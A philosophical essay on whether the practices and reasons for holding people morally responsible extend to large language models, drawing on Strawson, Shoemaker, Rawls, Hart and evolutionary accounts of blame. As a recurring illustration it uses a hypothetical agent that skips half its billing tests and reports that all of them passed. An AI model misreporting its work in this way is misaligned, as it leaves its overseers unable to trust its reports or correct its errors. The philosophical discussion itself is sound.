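# Whether the reasons for holding people morally responsible extend to large language models

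## What holding someone responsible involves, and what a language model is

Moral responsibility is the relation to an act that makes a person open to praise or blame for it. People praise, blame, resent, thank, punish and excuse one another for what they do. These shared habits make up the responsibility practice, and philosophers have offered many reasons for it. Some hold that wrongdoers deserve blame, others that blame makes people behave better. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do work that people used to do, and some of what they produce would get a person reprimanded. The question is whether the reasons for reprimanding the person also apply to the program. Answering it requires some distinctions that everyday talk of responsibility blurs, and a plain account of what the program is.

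Suppose Mara, an inspector at a water company, writes in her report on Friday that she tested a relief valve when she didn't. The valve is stuck, and on Sunday a pipe bursts and floods a bookshop.

Mara's report helped cause the flood, since an honest one would have brought out a repair crew. This makes her causally responsible, but doesn't settle whether she is to blame. Caruso and Pereboom point out in *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* that a fallen branch can be causally responsible for a damaged roof, and an infant for a ruined shirt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, calling Mara morally responsible means, roughly, judging that she has certain powers and capacities and that her behaviour arose in the right way from her using them. Other people hold her responsible when they respond to her accordingly, as the bookseller does by resenting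 her and the manager does by reprimanding her.

Being responsible is different from being held responsible. If nobody ever checks the report, Mara is responsible but nobody holds her responsible. If the manager misreads the signature and disciplines a colleague, he holds the colleague responsible for something the colleague did not do. Philosophers disagree about how far facts about responsibility are independent of the practice of holding people responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace doubts that anyone can make sense of these facts wholly prior to the practice. He thinks they depend on it in some way, and he uses its norms of fairness to work out who counts as responsible.

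Most accounts share three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the likely consequences, and freedom to choose. In Mara's case, if a contractor had swapped the labels and she had tested the wrong valve in good faith, she would not have known that her report was false. If her manager had threatened her, she would not have been free in the ordinary sense. Either fact would excuse her, at least in part, but she would still be a responsible adult. Philosophers would call a four-year-old who scribbled a tick on the form exempt, meaning that nobody can reasonably demand better of the child in the first place. Much of the dispute about language models concerns exemption, because people can argue about a particular model's excuses only if models are not exempt.

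### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Even with causation set aside, "morally responsible" may not name one thing. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that it covers three.

An act is attributable to a person when it reflects who she is. Mara's false entry is attributable to her if it shows that she cares more about an early weekend than about other people's cellars. It would not be attributable to her if she had been writing nonsense because of a sedative her doctor prescribed by mistake.

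A person is answerable for an act when it is connected to her capacity to judge what is worth doing in a way that entitles others to ask her to justify it. The manager can ask Mara, "Why did you decide to do that?", a question Caruso and Pereboom give as typical, and her answer will show what she took to be a reason.

A person is accountable when others may sanction her for failing to meet a demand, even if the sanction is only an angry word. Holding someone accountable can involve resentment and indignation, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson counted among the "reactive attitudes", as well as formal punishment.

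Now suppose Mara lied to protect her brother, who had neglected the valve. He has treated her badly for years and she thinks he deserves no protection, but she cannot stop caring about him. Shoemaker discusses similar attachments, such as a mother's care for a son who has become a serial killer. On his view, they belong to a person's deepest self even though the person can offer no reasons for them. Mara's loyalty would then be attributable to her, but she would not be answerable for it, though she would still be answerable for the lie.

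Or suppose that Mara learned the trade at sixteen, in a depot where everyone faked inspections and the supervisors drove out anyone who objected. She can explain why she wrote what she did and follow the criticism, so she is answerable. It is less clear whether she is fully accountable. Gary Watson, who drew the earlier distinction between attributability and accountability, thought that sanctions raise questions of fairness that attribution alone does not. Blame might have to be milder for someone whose circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard to learn to respect the standard.

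Smith (2012) rejected this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, arguing that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On Smith's approach, Mara's loyalty does rest on reasons of a sort, in the history she and her brother share. A mother who gave her son up at birth would presumably not feel the same unshakeable care. Smith also objected that if a trait were attributable merely because it explained someone's conduct, people would be responsible for their obsessive-compulsive disorder, and most of us think they are not.

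Smith's argument about accountability uses one of Shoemaker's own examples. Each year a husband misses his wife's hints and gives her carnations, the flowers she likes least. She is quietly disappointed, and Shoemaker counts the husband as only answerable. Smith rewrites the story so that the wife finally loses her temper. The husband has behaved just as before, so it would be odd if her different reaction changed the kind of responsibility he bears. Smith concludes that differences in how harshly people respond reflect how serious the failing was and other factors, such as the relationship between the parties. She admits that she cannot use examples to settle the dispute about emotional attachments.

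The disagreement affects how to assess a new kind of candidate. If Shoemaker is right, something could be responsible in one sense and not in another. If Smith is right, responsibility depends entirely on whether it makes sense to ask the candidate to justify itself. The three terms are useful either way, because tracing an act to someone's character, asking for reasons and imposing a penalty are different things to do, even if they share one precondition.

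### Desert, good effects and free will

Suppose that Mara retires the day after the flood. She will never inspect another valve, a reprimand would not change her, and nobody else would hear of it. Someone who thinks she still deserves a reprimand, simply because she did wrong and knew it, believes in basic desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018) quotes Derk Pereboom's definition, which says that the agent would deserve blame or praise just because she performed the action and understood its moral status. The good or harm that the response does plays no part. Some philosophers illustrate this with an all-knowing judge who treats people differently after death, when reward and punishment can no longer be useful. If any difference in treatment still seems right, only basic desert can explain why.

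Forward-looking reasons depend on the effects that this test removes. A manager might reprimand a younger Mara to make her more honest, to keep other shops dry, or to help her and the bookseller get back on decent terms. Pereboom relies on aims of this kind, which he calls moral formation, protection and reconciliation. In 1930, Moritz Schlick went further and defined responsibility itself in terms of influence. He wrote that asking who is responsible means asking about "the correct point of application of the motive", or where reward or punishment would have an effect.

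Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas combine the two approaches. On their kind of view, the manager may think only about what Mara deserves, but its effects are what justify the practice of treating people as deserving. Similarly, a referee awards a penalty because a player committed a foul, and the rule against fouls exists because it makes games better. Caruso and Pereboom call this kind of desert non-basic because it depends on a further justification.

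Whether anyone has basic desert depends on how much control people have over what they do, which is traditionally called "free will". Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix every event, including every choice. Compatibilists hold that Mara could act freely and be responsible even if determinism is true, for instance because she acted as she chose and nobody forced her. Incompatibilists reply that if her choice followed inevitably from events before her birth, it was not up to her. Incompatibilists who think that people do have free will, and that determinism is therefore false, are called libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics. Sceptics think that nobody has the control that basic desert requires. Many of them, including Pereboom, argue that neither chance nor necessity would provide it, and they accept forward-looking blame but reject blame based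 on basic desert. Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In the results comparing 2020 with 2009, the 2020 figures are about 63% accepting or leaning towards compatibilism, 13% towards libertarianism and 10% towards no free will.

### Legal responsibility and responsibility for a task

A sceptic about desert need not object to the bookseller's lawsuit. Civil liability is a duty to pay for damage, and Caruso and Pereboom argue that the injured party's rights, together with some weaker notion of responsibility, are enough to justify it. People often owe compensation for damage that was not their fault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, most people think that a customer who slips and breaks a vase should make some amends, but few would call him blameworthy. Under strict liability, a person is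 legally liable for certain harms even if she could not have prevented them.

A court can make one party pay for another's wrong. Under vicarious liability, it can treat an employee's negligence as the company's own, even if the company hired carefully, as Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* explains. An employer is liable only for wrongs within the scope of employment, which courts judge by the type of work and the employee's motive, according to Geistfeld (2024). Filing inspection reports is plainly Mara's job, so the bookseller has good reason to sue the water company. If the valve had held, Mara would have told the same lie, but the bookseller would have no damage to claim for. So a court could make somebody pay for what a language model did without finding that anyone or anything was to blame.

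One everyday sense of "responsible" already applies to machines. A surgeon or a bridge inspector is responsible for certain tasks because of her role, and Caruso and Pereboom allow that an AI that locates and detonates landmines is responsible for its tasks in the same sense. A company can likewise make a language model "responsible for" its customer emails by assigning it that task, which implies nothing about praise or blame.

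### How a language model works

A large language model is a program that continues text. It contains numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The program handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input, called the context, consists of the operator's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the text the model has produced so far. The program combines the context with the weights in a fixed series of calculations to assign a probability to every token that could come next. After "the valve passed its pressure", most of the probability might fall on "test". The software then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. Picking a token this way is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

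The weights begin as random numbers. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the program works through trillions of tokens of text from websites, books and computer code. At each point it predicts the next token, and the training software shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Predicting human writing well takes more than grammar, because that writing is full of facts, arguments, accusations, excuses and apologies. A pretrained model can therefore continue all of these fluently.

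Developers then train the model further on sample conversations, so that it replies as an assistant with a fairly steady character. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own outputs. It makes many attempts at a task, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a program that runs the model's code, a person comparing two replies, or another model applying written criteria. Training then makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers call the score a reward, but it is only a number used in the calculation. As of late 2026, this stage plays a large part in making models good at mathematics, programming and long tasks, and it is one reason "imitating human text" no longer fully describes their training. It also favours long written reasoning, which models now commonly produce before answering.

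Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. A user who scolds it changes the context of that conversation but not the weights, which change only if the developer trains the model again, perhaps on transcripts that include the scolding. Memory tools partly overcome this limit by saving notes from one conversation and inserting them into the context of later ones. The model can then use what a user told it last month, even though its weights haven't changed.

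An agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. When the context fills, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Agents can search the web, edit files, send messages and start other agents. In late 2026 they can work for hours with little supervision. Engineers call such systems autonomous, meaning they can do complex work for long periods without human involvement. Moral philosophers use the same word for acting on one's own authentic thoughts and motives, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the two.

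The weights are a file that a company can copy onto as many machines as it can afford, and each machine can process many conversations at once. One model therefore has many instances running at the same time. An instance is one run of the weights on one conversation or task. Instances of a model have the same weights but separate contexts, so what a user tells one instance does not reach the others unless software passes it on. The persona is the character that the instances present, including its name and manner, and different instructions can produce different personas from the same weights.

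Something very similar to Mara's case can happen with an agent. A company assigns an agent to test its billing software overnight, and in the morning the agent reports that every test passed, although it skipped half of them. Which entity would be responsible, if any, is a separate question, and even asking for an explanation is more complicated than it was with Mara. If the company has kept the agent's context, it can ask the same run. If it hasn't, a new instance will answer, with the same weights as the one that wrote the report but no information about the night's work beyond the saved logs.

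## Deciding which question to ask: extending the human practice or starting from first principles

One way to find out whether a language model can be responsible is to check it against the conditions philosophers have listed for people. Tim Duffy's blog post *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?* does this with four conditions taken from a skim of the literature. First, a responsible agent must be able to consider reasons and act on them. Duffy thinks models pass easily, because whether an argument persuades a model depends on how strong the argument is. Second, the agent needs at least compatibilist free will. He sees little difference here, since genes, environment and chance determine what people do, much as weights, context and chance determine what a model does. Third, holding the agent responsible should lead it to choose better, and he expects that models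 would follow their values more consistently if people treated them as moral agents. Fourth, views based on desert require human-like consciousness. Duffy has no idea whether models have it, but he gives those views less weight.

He concludes that models meet most or all of the conditions, and that what they do can merit praise or blame. He leans towards blaming the particular instance. He wouldn't use these conclusions to justify rewarding or punishing models, and he would generally leave legal accountability with their developers, hosts or users.

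A reader replied that people hold one another responsible partly out of convention, and that philosophers arrived at many of their reasons by looking for something to explain the convention. The reader would be surprised if most of those reasons were sound. If they aren't, a model could meet every condition on Duffy's list and it would mean little. So the reader separated the question of whether people can justify holding models responsible the way they justify holding each other responsible from the question of whether reasoning from first principles would lead anyone to hold models responsible at all.

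Duffy's post uses both approaches. Asking whether models respond to reasons applies an existing standard for human responsibility. The question of whether models behave better when people treat them as moral agents starts from first principles, since someone who had never heard of blame could still ask it. The two kinds of argument are easier to assess separately.

### The two arguments

The extension argument runs as follows:

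1. Reason J justifies holding people responsible.
2. J does so because people have feature F.
3. Language models have F.
4. So J also justifies holding language models responsible.

If J is "blame makes people behave better" and F is "people can recognise a reason and act on it", this is close to part of Duffy's argument.

The first premise is false if J is a bad reason, or if J explains why people blame each other but doesn't justify it. In either case, proving that models have F wouldn't settle whether they should be held responsible.

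The second premise is false if J needs something other than F, or more than F. Duffy notes that desert theorists and forward-looking theorists both require an agent to respond to reasons. On a desert view, this means the agent must have been able to act on the reasons at the time, while on a forward-looking view it must be able to change afterwards, or blame will do no good. "Responds to reasons" therefore stands for a different F on each view. Mara, the inspector who faked the valve test, meets both requirements because she could have tested the valve and will remember the reprimand. The agent that skipped half the billing tests overnight might meet only the first. Perhaps it could have followed the instruction to run them all, but if the company has closed that run, a reprimand typed into a new conversation reaches an instance with no memory of that night.

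The third premise is false if models lack F, or have only something else with the same name. For example, showing that a model is "autonomous" in the engineers' sense doesn't show that it is autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

Even if all three premises are true, J may be only a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Blaming the billing agent might do some good and still be a poor idea, because it distracts from the company that never checked the logs. A failed extension argument also doesn't show that models are not responsible. If J is unsound for people, some other reason might still apply to both people and models.

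A first-principles argument has a different shape:

1. People ought to treat a kind of entity in whatever way best serves aims, and respects claims, that they can defend without assuming that the responsibility practice is justified.
2. For language models, holding them responsible is part of that way.
3. So people ought to hold language models responsible.

The case for blaming models depends mostly on how blame compares with the alternatives. A company can retrain a model, take away some of its tools, or have a second program compare each report with the logs. Blame has to work better than these measures or add something to them. A conclusion about *holding* models responsible also doesn't imply that they *are* responsible.

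### Why explaining a practice does not justify it

Suppose a water company always reprimands whoever signed the inspection form, even when two people did the inspection, because the form has room for only one signature and the managers therefore have only one name. That may fully explain how the habit arose, but it is no reason to continue it, and an inspector who signed for a careless colleague could fairly complain.

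An explanation can supply part of a justification if it mentions something worth having. Quigley (2024) shows how in *Compatibilism and Truly Minimal Morality*, using an account of resentment and indignation from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus. In many situations each person does better by cheating, whatever the others do, though everyone would be better off if nobody cheated. Laws alone don't solve this problem, because someone has to enforce them honestly even when taking a bribe would pay better. On Gaus's account, groups solved it when enough of their members were disposed to follow rules and to punish rule-breakers, even when the punishers themselves ended up worse off. Anger motivated them to punish, and these groups did better than their rivals.

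So far this explains why people get angry with cheats but doesn't justify their anger, since evolved tendencies can be harmful, as the taste for too much sugar is. Quigley adds the moral premise that losing cooperative society would be decisively bad. Together with the evolutionary account, this justifies as much blame and punishment as cooperation needs. That may be much less than people now hand out, since Quigley thinks people may have evolved to be far more punitive than necessary. An extension argument that takes its J from this account also needs the moral premise, and has to show that cooperation depends on blaming models as well as people.

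### Justifying a practice and justifying an act within it

*Two Concepts of Rules* (Rawls 1955) gives the example of a boy who asks his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday. The father says that the man robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, his father will talk about protecting good people from bad ones. A judge answers questions like the first one by looking to the past, while a legislator decides whether to have such a system by looking to its effects.

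Rawls used "practice" to mean an activity defined by rules that set out its offices, moves and penalties. A batter who asks for a fourth strike, claiming that it would be best on the whole this time, hasn't understood baseball. He can argue for changing the rules, but then he is speaking as a reformer.

Rules define blame less completely than they define baseball. Nobody legislated blame, and a person can resent an injury without knowing any rules, whereas nobody can steal a base outside a game. Still, "Why blame Mara?" and "Why blame anyone?" have different answers, and the difference matters when people consider blaming a new kind of thing. "It filed a false report" explains why people should blame the billing agent in particular only if models are already among the things people blame. Suppose a baseball team sends out a pitching machine, and someone accuses it of a balk, an illegal motion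 by the pitcher. The league has to decide whether its rules for pitchers cover machines before the umpire can make the call, because watching the machine more closely can't settle that question.

Rawls also warned against judging an institution by one convenient case. He imagined "telishment", a system in which officials may secretly frame an innocent man when they think this will prevent a wave of crimes. A single frame-up might do some good, but in a society that allowed them, nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty, and everyone would have to wonder whether they would be next. Similarly, a company might calm an angry client by blaming its billing agent for a mistake. If every company could do this whenever it liked, clients would never know whether they had been told the real cause.

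The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a related distinction between the general aim that justifies having punishment, which he took to be reducing future wrongdoing, and its distribution, which concerns whom to punish (Gardner 2008, *H.L.A. Hart's Punishment and Responsibility*). Rawls hoped that a practice with good effects overall would include a rule against punishing the innocent, but Hart doubted that good effects could fully explain the rule. Jeremy Bentham had argued that punishing innocent people is useless because threats can't deter them, and Hart replied that punishing them might still deter others. According to teaching notes from Pomona College, this is because people who can control themselves will take more care if they know that nobody will listen to excuses. Hart concluded that a separate principle of justice must protect the innocent. Gardner thinks Hart missed Rawls's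 main point, which was about how rules give reasons, but doesn't claim that Rawls succeeded in explaining this protection.

If Hart is right, a good aim is not enough to support an extension argument. Publicly blaming one billing agent might frighten a hundred companies into checking their logs, even if the agent were no more at fault than the stuck valve. So J must also show that the agent is a fit target for blame.

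Hart criticized what he called the "definitional stop", which some philosophers used to dismiss the worry about punishing the innocent by saying that punishment is, by definition, for the guilty. He replied that people would still want to know why they should keep punishment, so defined, rather than detain and treat anyone dangerous. Someone who says that nobody can blame a machine, because blame is by definition for persons, makes the same move. They may be right about the word, but we would still have to decide whether to keep the practice as it is.

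### Strawson on justifying the practice as a whole

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1963) rejected the assumption that the practice of holding people responsible, as a whole, needs a justification. He was responding to a debate about determinism in which "optimists" justified blame by its usefulness and "pessimists" thought it required a freedom that determinism would rule out. Strawson thought both were looking for the wrong kind of justification.

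Strawson started from how much people mind what others feel towards them. If someone treads on my hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of malice, but I won't resent it in the same way. Having ordinary relationships with people means being open to such reactions. A person can suspend them for a while and take the "objective attitude", seeing someone as a case to manage, treat or train, but Strawson doubted that anyone could keep this up towards everybody. Within this framework of reactions, people can criticise and justify many things, such as whether Mara has a good excuse. But the framework as a whole, he wrote, "neither calls for, nor permits, an external 'rational' justification". He compared it to induction, the habit of drawing conclusions about new cases from past ones. People can refine their rules for induction, but they never chose to reason this way and couldn't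 stop.

On this view, asserting the first premise of the extension argument is already a mistake. The reader who replied to Duffy suspected that philosophers had offered bad reasons for the convention, but Strawson thought they shouldn't have looked for reasons in the first place.

Philosophers disagree about why Strawson thought so. Some take him to mean that people are psychologically unable to give up these attitudes. Others take his point to be conceptual: notions such as guilt get their content from the practice, so nobody can use them to support or condemn the whole practice at once. Pamela Hieronymi thinks neither reading is enough, because Strawson accuses his opponents of something like self-contradiction. For instance, people suspend resentment towards someone whose psychology is abnormal, and he says that no consistent theory could imply that *everyone* is abnormal. Hieronymi traces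 this accusation to his view of moral demands and relationships.

D. Justin Coates reads Strawson as offering a justification for the practice of holding people responsible. Ordinary relationships between people are justified, and they would be impossible without the practice, so the practice is justified. De Mesel (2018), in *Are Our Moral Responsibility Practices Justified?*, objects that Strawson followed Wittgenstein in holding that some things are neither justified nor unjustified, because we take them for granted whenever we question anything. If relationships are like this, so is the practice they depend on. It would then make sense to ask why someone resents a particular person, but it would be misguided to ask for a justification of why we resent people at all.

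In *Revisiting Strawsonian Arguments from Inescapability*, Szigeti (2012) distinguishes and rejects four arguments in Strawson's work, all based on the idea that people can't escape the practice of holding people responsible or would have no good reason to. One is that resentment is too natural to give up. Szigeti replies that a person with a general tendency to resent can still restrain it on each occasion. Even if the urge were irresistible, that wouldn't justify it, since Strawson accepts that resentment is out of place when the offender has a good excuse. Another argument appeals to what people would lose, such as forgiveness, or indignation on a stranger's behalf. Szigeti agrees that these are valuable, but says people might reasonably give them up for a life with less guilt or a better system of sanctions. Against the claim that not everyone can be abnormal, he cites Paul Russell's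 answer that everyone could still be *incapacitated*.

Strawson as De Mesel reads him is harder to criticise, because he never says that the practice is justified. Szigeti anticipates this defence. He replies that if determinism can't undermine the practice because the practice is inescapable, it still hasn't been shown that inescapability can protect it. This seems right to me as a criticism of the human case, but the case of models doesn't depend on it.

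### Whether to admit a newcomer

Even if Strawson was right about people, on any of these readings, it doesn't follow that anyone should blame language models. Language models are recent, so blaming them can't be something that human society has always included. On Coates's reading, the practice is justified because relationships between people need it, and those relationships would survive if everyone exempted every model. The bookseller could still resent Mara, and later forgive her. The point that not everyone can be abnormal doesn't support blaming models either, because a newcomer can be abnormal by the standards of everyone already there.

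Strawson thought people could not choose whether to have a practice of holding one another responsible, but that if they could, they should decide by assessing "the gains and losses to human life". People can choose whether to extend the practice to models, so someone who agrees with everything he wrote about people still has to ask from first principles whether to do so. His test mentions only human life, and he had no reason to consider whether a model might have interests of its own.

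An advocate of extension could reply that the practice already has a way of admitting new members. Strawson describes how parents treat a young child partly as a responsible person and partly as something to manage. They respond in part to what the child is becoming, and holding the child responsible starts as rehearsal and gradually becomes genuine. He also remarks in passing that people "now" think the demand for goodwill covers all human beings, which suggests it once covered fewer. Admitting models might be another such change within the practice, one that needs no outside justification.

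Two differences weaken the comparison with children. Parents have grown up themselves and know roughly what children grow into, but nobody knows what models will develop into. A scolding also becomes part of a child's upbringing whether or not anyone plans it, whereas it affects a model's weights only if a developer trains on it.

Leaving the decision to existing habits creates another problem. Victoria McGeer compares being responsible to being fashionable, which is a fact at a given time and place, but one that people's habits create. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) discusses Jules Holroyd's objection that such conventionalism poorly accommodates the standpoints of neurodivergent disabled people. If habits determine who counts as responsible, a person excluded by those habits can't argue that everyone else has missed a fact about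 that person. The present exclusion of models is therefore poor evidence that people ought to exclude them, just as a habit of blaming chatbots would be poor evidence that chatbots ought to be blamed.

### Describing the concept and improving it

Quigley offers a way to criticise the practice while accepting its authority over particular cases. He builds on Shoemaker's comparison between being responsible and being funny. Nobody can fully explain what makes a joke funny without mentioning what people find funny. Quigley adds that if everyone in the relevant group finds a joke amusing, "That's not funny" doesn't quite make sense as a criticism, but "That shouldn't be funny" does. Reformers have persuaded people to stop laughing at many things. Similarly, he thinks it is a mistake to say that wrongdoers "aren't really responsible" because determinism is true, but a critic can say that they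 *shouldn't be* responsible and try to change the practice so that they aren't.

Someone who says the billing agent isn't responsible may be right by the standards most people now use, but someone who says it should be is proposing to change those standards. Quigley judges such proposals by what cooperative society needs. Societies have so far managed without blaming software, though they may need some way to keep agents' reports honest as agents do more of the work. His argument would support blaming agents only if gentler methods weren't enough.

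The comparison with humour also raises the awkward question of whether small children would become blameworthy if people began to blame them for everything they did. Shoemaker says they would not, because being blameworthy means meriting anger, not just provoking it. But he explains what merits anger partly by how humans are built to respond, and Quigley doubts that this is enough to rule out bad results. These built-in responses are an even less reliable guide to language models, because humans evolved without encountering them.

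Manuel Vargas similarly separates diagnosing the concept of responsibility people have from prescribing the one they ought to have. According to *Anchoring a Revisionist Account of Moral Responsibility* (McCormick 2013), Vargas holds that we may be unable to learn what responsibility is from our intuitions, and that we have no good grounds for thinking we ever can. Even those sympathetic to Strawson need this distinction. *Minimal Optimism* (Emilsson 2024), a dissertation on Strawson, notes that the optimism it defends doesn't straightforwardly extend to our particular conception of responsibility.

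To extend the human practice to models, a philosopher usually starts with intuitions about human cases, such as a clerk who is threatened or a child who scribbles, works out which feature those intuitions depend on, and looks for that feature in a model. If this succeeds, it shows whether models fit the concept of responsibility that people already have. Someone with Vargas's outlook would still ask whether that concept is a good one, even for people.

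Prescription also carries a risk of changing the subject. McCormick reports Michael McKenna and Derk Pereboom's worry that a sufficiently revised account of responsibility is no longer about responsibility. Vargas can answer that the revised concept still counts as responsibility if it plays the same role, which includes regulating judgements about who deserves praise and blame. Suppose a developer announces that it "holds its models responsible", and means that it retrains any model that files false reports. Retraining may be the right response but, like replacing the stuck valve, it involves no judgement about what the model deserves.

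McCormick herself thinks a different objection is more serious. Vargas justifies the practice by saying it makes people more sensitive to moral considerations. People do value this sensitivity, but they could be wrong to. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that they should go on blaming, because encouragement and moral argument might produce the same sensitivity. Anyone who recommends blaming models for its good effects has to address whether the effects are good and whether something else would bring them about.

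### When agreement between the two routes is evidence

The reader who replied to Duffy hoped that the two lines of analysis would converge over time. The significance of any convergence would depend on why it happened.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each route leads to the answer "yes" 80% of the time when people ought to hold models responsible and 30% of the time when they ought not to. If someone starts out undecided, at 50%, one "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which brings her to about 73%. If the two routes' errors are independent, a second "yes" multiplies the odds by 2.7 again and brings her to about 88%. If the routes share the same source of error and so always lead to the same answer, the second "yes" adds no evidence and she should stay at 73%.

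The two approaches can easily share a mistake. Suppose a philosopher thinks it fair to blame Mara because she could see why the test mattered and could have done it. He takes responsiveness to reasons as his F, finds it in a model, and extends the practice. Then he tries to start afresh by imagining a society with no history of blame and proposing that it hold responsible anything that can see a reason and act on it. The rule strikes him as obviously fair because it is the intuition he began with. McCormick makes a related point against Vargas. If Vargas distrusts intuitions about responsibility, he can't simply rely on the intuition that moral sensitivity is valuable, but has to explain why that one is more trustworthy.

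Agreement between the two approaches is stronger evidence when the first-principles argument draws on something other than the habit of blaming people. For example, if an experiment found that agents filed fewer false reports when developers trained them on users' reproaches rather than plain error logs, this would support a forward-looking reason for holding them responsible without assuming anything about desert. Both approaches would still assume that false reports are bad, but hardly anyone thinks this belief is a by-product of the convention of blame. A useful check is to write out both arguments, remove any intuition about blame that they share, and see whether either conclusion still follows.

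Many philosophers would find this too strict, because they treat intuitions about cases as evidence and adjust principles and intuitions until the two fit together. Even so, an intuition that appears in both arguments should count only once.

Disagreement between the two routes is informative too. Suppose a reason for blaming people seems to extend to models, but someone starting from first principles finds no case for blaming models. The reason may never have been sound for people. Or it may be sound, but people rely on blame because they have few other ways to change each other. The water company can't quickly rewrite Mara's character, but the developer of the billing agent can retrain the agent, perhaps without needing to blame it first.

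## Checking whether a reason justifies blame or only explains it

Most people who think Mara deserves a reprimand haven't compared theories of desert. It just seems right to them, and philosophers who defend desert often start from the same intuition. How much that intuition should count depends on what causes it. Suppose the pressure gauge next to Mara's valve has jammed at six bar. The pressure may really be six bar, but the needle would point there anyway, so the reading is no evidence of the pressure. A debunking argument extends this reasoning to beliefs. If a belief's causes would have produced it whether or not it was true, the fact that people hold it is no evidence for it. The extension argument depends on a reason that justifies blaming people, and some of the best-known candidates rest on feelings that people might have whether or not blame was justified.

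### Where the practice may have come from

On Gaus's account, anger moved people to punish, at their own risk, free riders who shared the food without helping to get it. This leaves a puzzle, because the punishment benefits the whole group, but each member does best if somebody else takes the risk.

In *The Evolutionary Roots of Moral Responsibility*, Fischborn (2023) proposes that people came to judge one another morally responsible because this let cooperators act together against free riders, which was safer than acting alone. In his analysis, the judgement requires at least four abilities: noticing that someone has broken a norm, wanting to respond, assessing what was in the offender's mind, and assessing whether the circumstances allow a response. Fischborn also distinguishes two senses in which blame can seem justified. Mara's manager may feel that it would be wrong to let her off (the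 demand sense) or that he is entitled to blame her (the permission sense).

Fischborn thinks these abilities came into use in two steps, a sequence he adapts from the psychologist Michael Tomasello. About 400,000 years ago our ancestors foraged in pairs, and it was enough to notice a violation and want to respond. Gibson (2026), in *Intention-Sensitivity in the Evolution of Moral Responsibility Judgment*, illustrates this with two foragers collecting honey. One climbs a tree and cuts down a beehive, which the other is supposed to catch in an animal hide. The catcher gets scared and jumps aside, and the hive smashes on the ground. The climber's anger makes the catcher less likely to do it again, and there are no onlookers to object. By about 200,000 years ago people lived in larger groups, where onlookers who thought a punishment unfair might turn on the punisher, so punishers benefited from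 judging beforehand how much support a punishment would have.

Fischborn accepts that early foragers understood a little about other minds, but he doubts that this ever stopped them from punishing. Gibson objects that our ancestors could tell deliberate acts from accidents before they had any morality, and that the difference would have mattered from the start, especially for choosing partners. A catcher who jumps from fright might improve with practice, but one who catches the hive and keeps all the honey is a bad partner however skilled he is.

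The evidence for this is indirect. Gibson argues that if an ability was available and useful, our ancestors probably used it, and has to answer the objection that cultures today assign blame differently. Fischborn relies partly on Christopher Boehm's survey of fifty present-day foraging societies, which Boehm takes to resemble ancient ones. These societies regularly punish offenders, but Boehm found no mention of anyone punishing people who declined to join in the punishment. This counts against Matteo Mameli's rival theory that people kept one another punishing by getting angry at anyone who wasn't angry at offenders.

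If something like this history is right, it supports some of our judgements about blame better than others. Foragers who mistook clumsy partners for thieves would have lost good partners, so we have some reason to trust people's sense of whether Mara lied on purpose. We have less reason to trust the manager's feeling that he is entitled to punish her. On Fischborn's account, that feeling developed by tracking what onlookers would accept, and onlookers sometimes accept the punishment of an innocent person.

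### Wiegman's argument against retributive intuitions

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, so punishing them has value beyond its effects. In *The Evolution of Retribution*, Wiegman (2017) argues that our intuitions are no evidence for this belief, because of how anger works. An angry person wants to hit back because of what has already happened, whereas someone who plans ahead values an action for its expected effects.

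He illustrates this with a game run by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. Four anonymous players each had 20 units of money and could put any amount into a common project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each player, so investing benefited the group at the investor's expense. If three players invested everything and the fourth invested nothing, the three finished with 24 units each and the free rider with 44. By the sixth round, 59% of players were investing nothing.

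In another version, players could fine one another, paying one unit for every three that the target lost. In the sixth round, 39% invested everything and 78% invested at least 15 units. Players knew they would never meet the same person again, so they could not gain later from fining a free rider. Even so, more than 80% fined someone at least once, and they did it just as often in the final round. When the researchers described imaginary free riders, players reported more anger the further the free rider's investment fell below the others'.

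Wiegman's argument then goes as follows:

1. Anger makes punishment seem worthwhile apart from anything it will achieve.
2. Anger evolved to have this effect because punishment had good results, such as deterring free riders.
3. A feeling is evidence for a fact only if the two are connected. The feeling must depend on the fact, or the fact on the feeling, or both on some third thing.
4. If anger evolved as step 2 describes, it has no such connection with any value that punishment has apart from its results.
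5. So the feeling is no evidence that punishment has that value.

The argument depends most on its fourth step. The feeling doesn't depend on the value, because people would have evolved the same anger as long as it deterred free riders, even if nobody ever deserved to suffer. The value can't depend on the feeling either, because it would then depend indirectly on deterrence and might disappear in a society where too few people punish to deter anyone. A value that has nothing to do with results couldn't disappear for that reason. Wiegman also finds it hard to see what third thing could explain both. Unless God had arranged it, any match between anger and desert would be luck.

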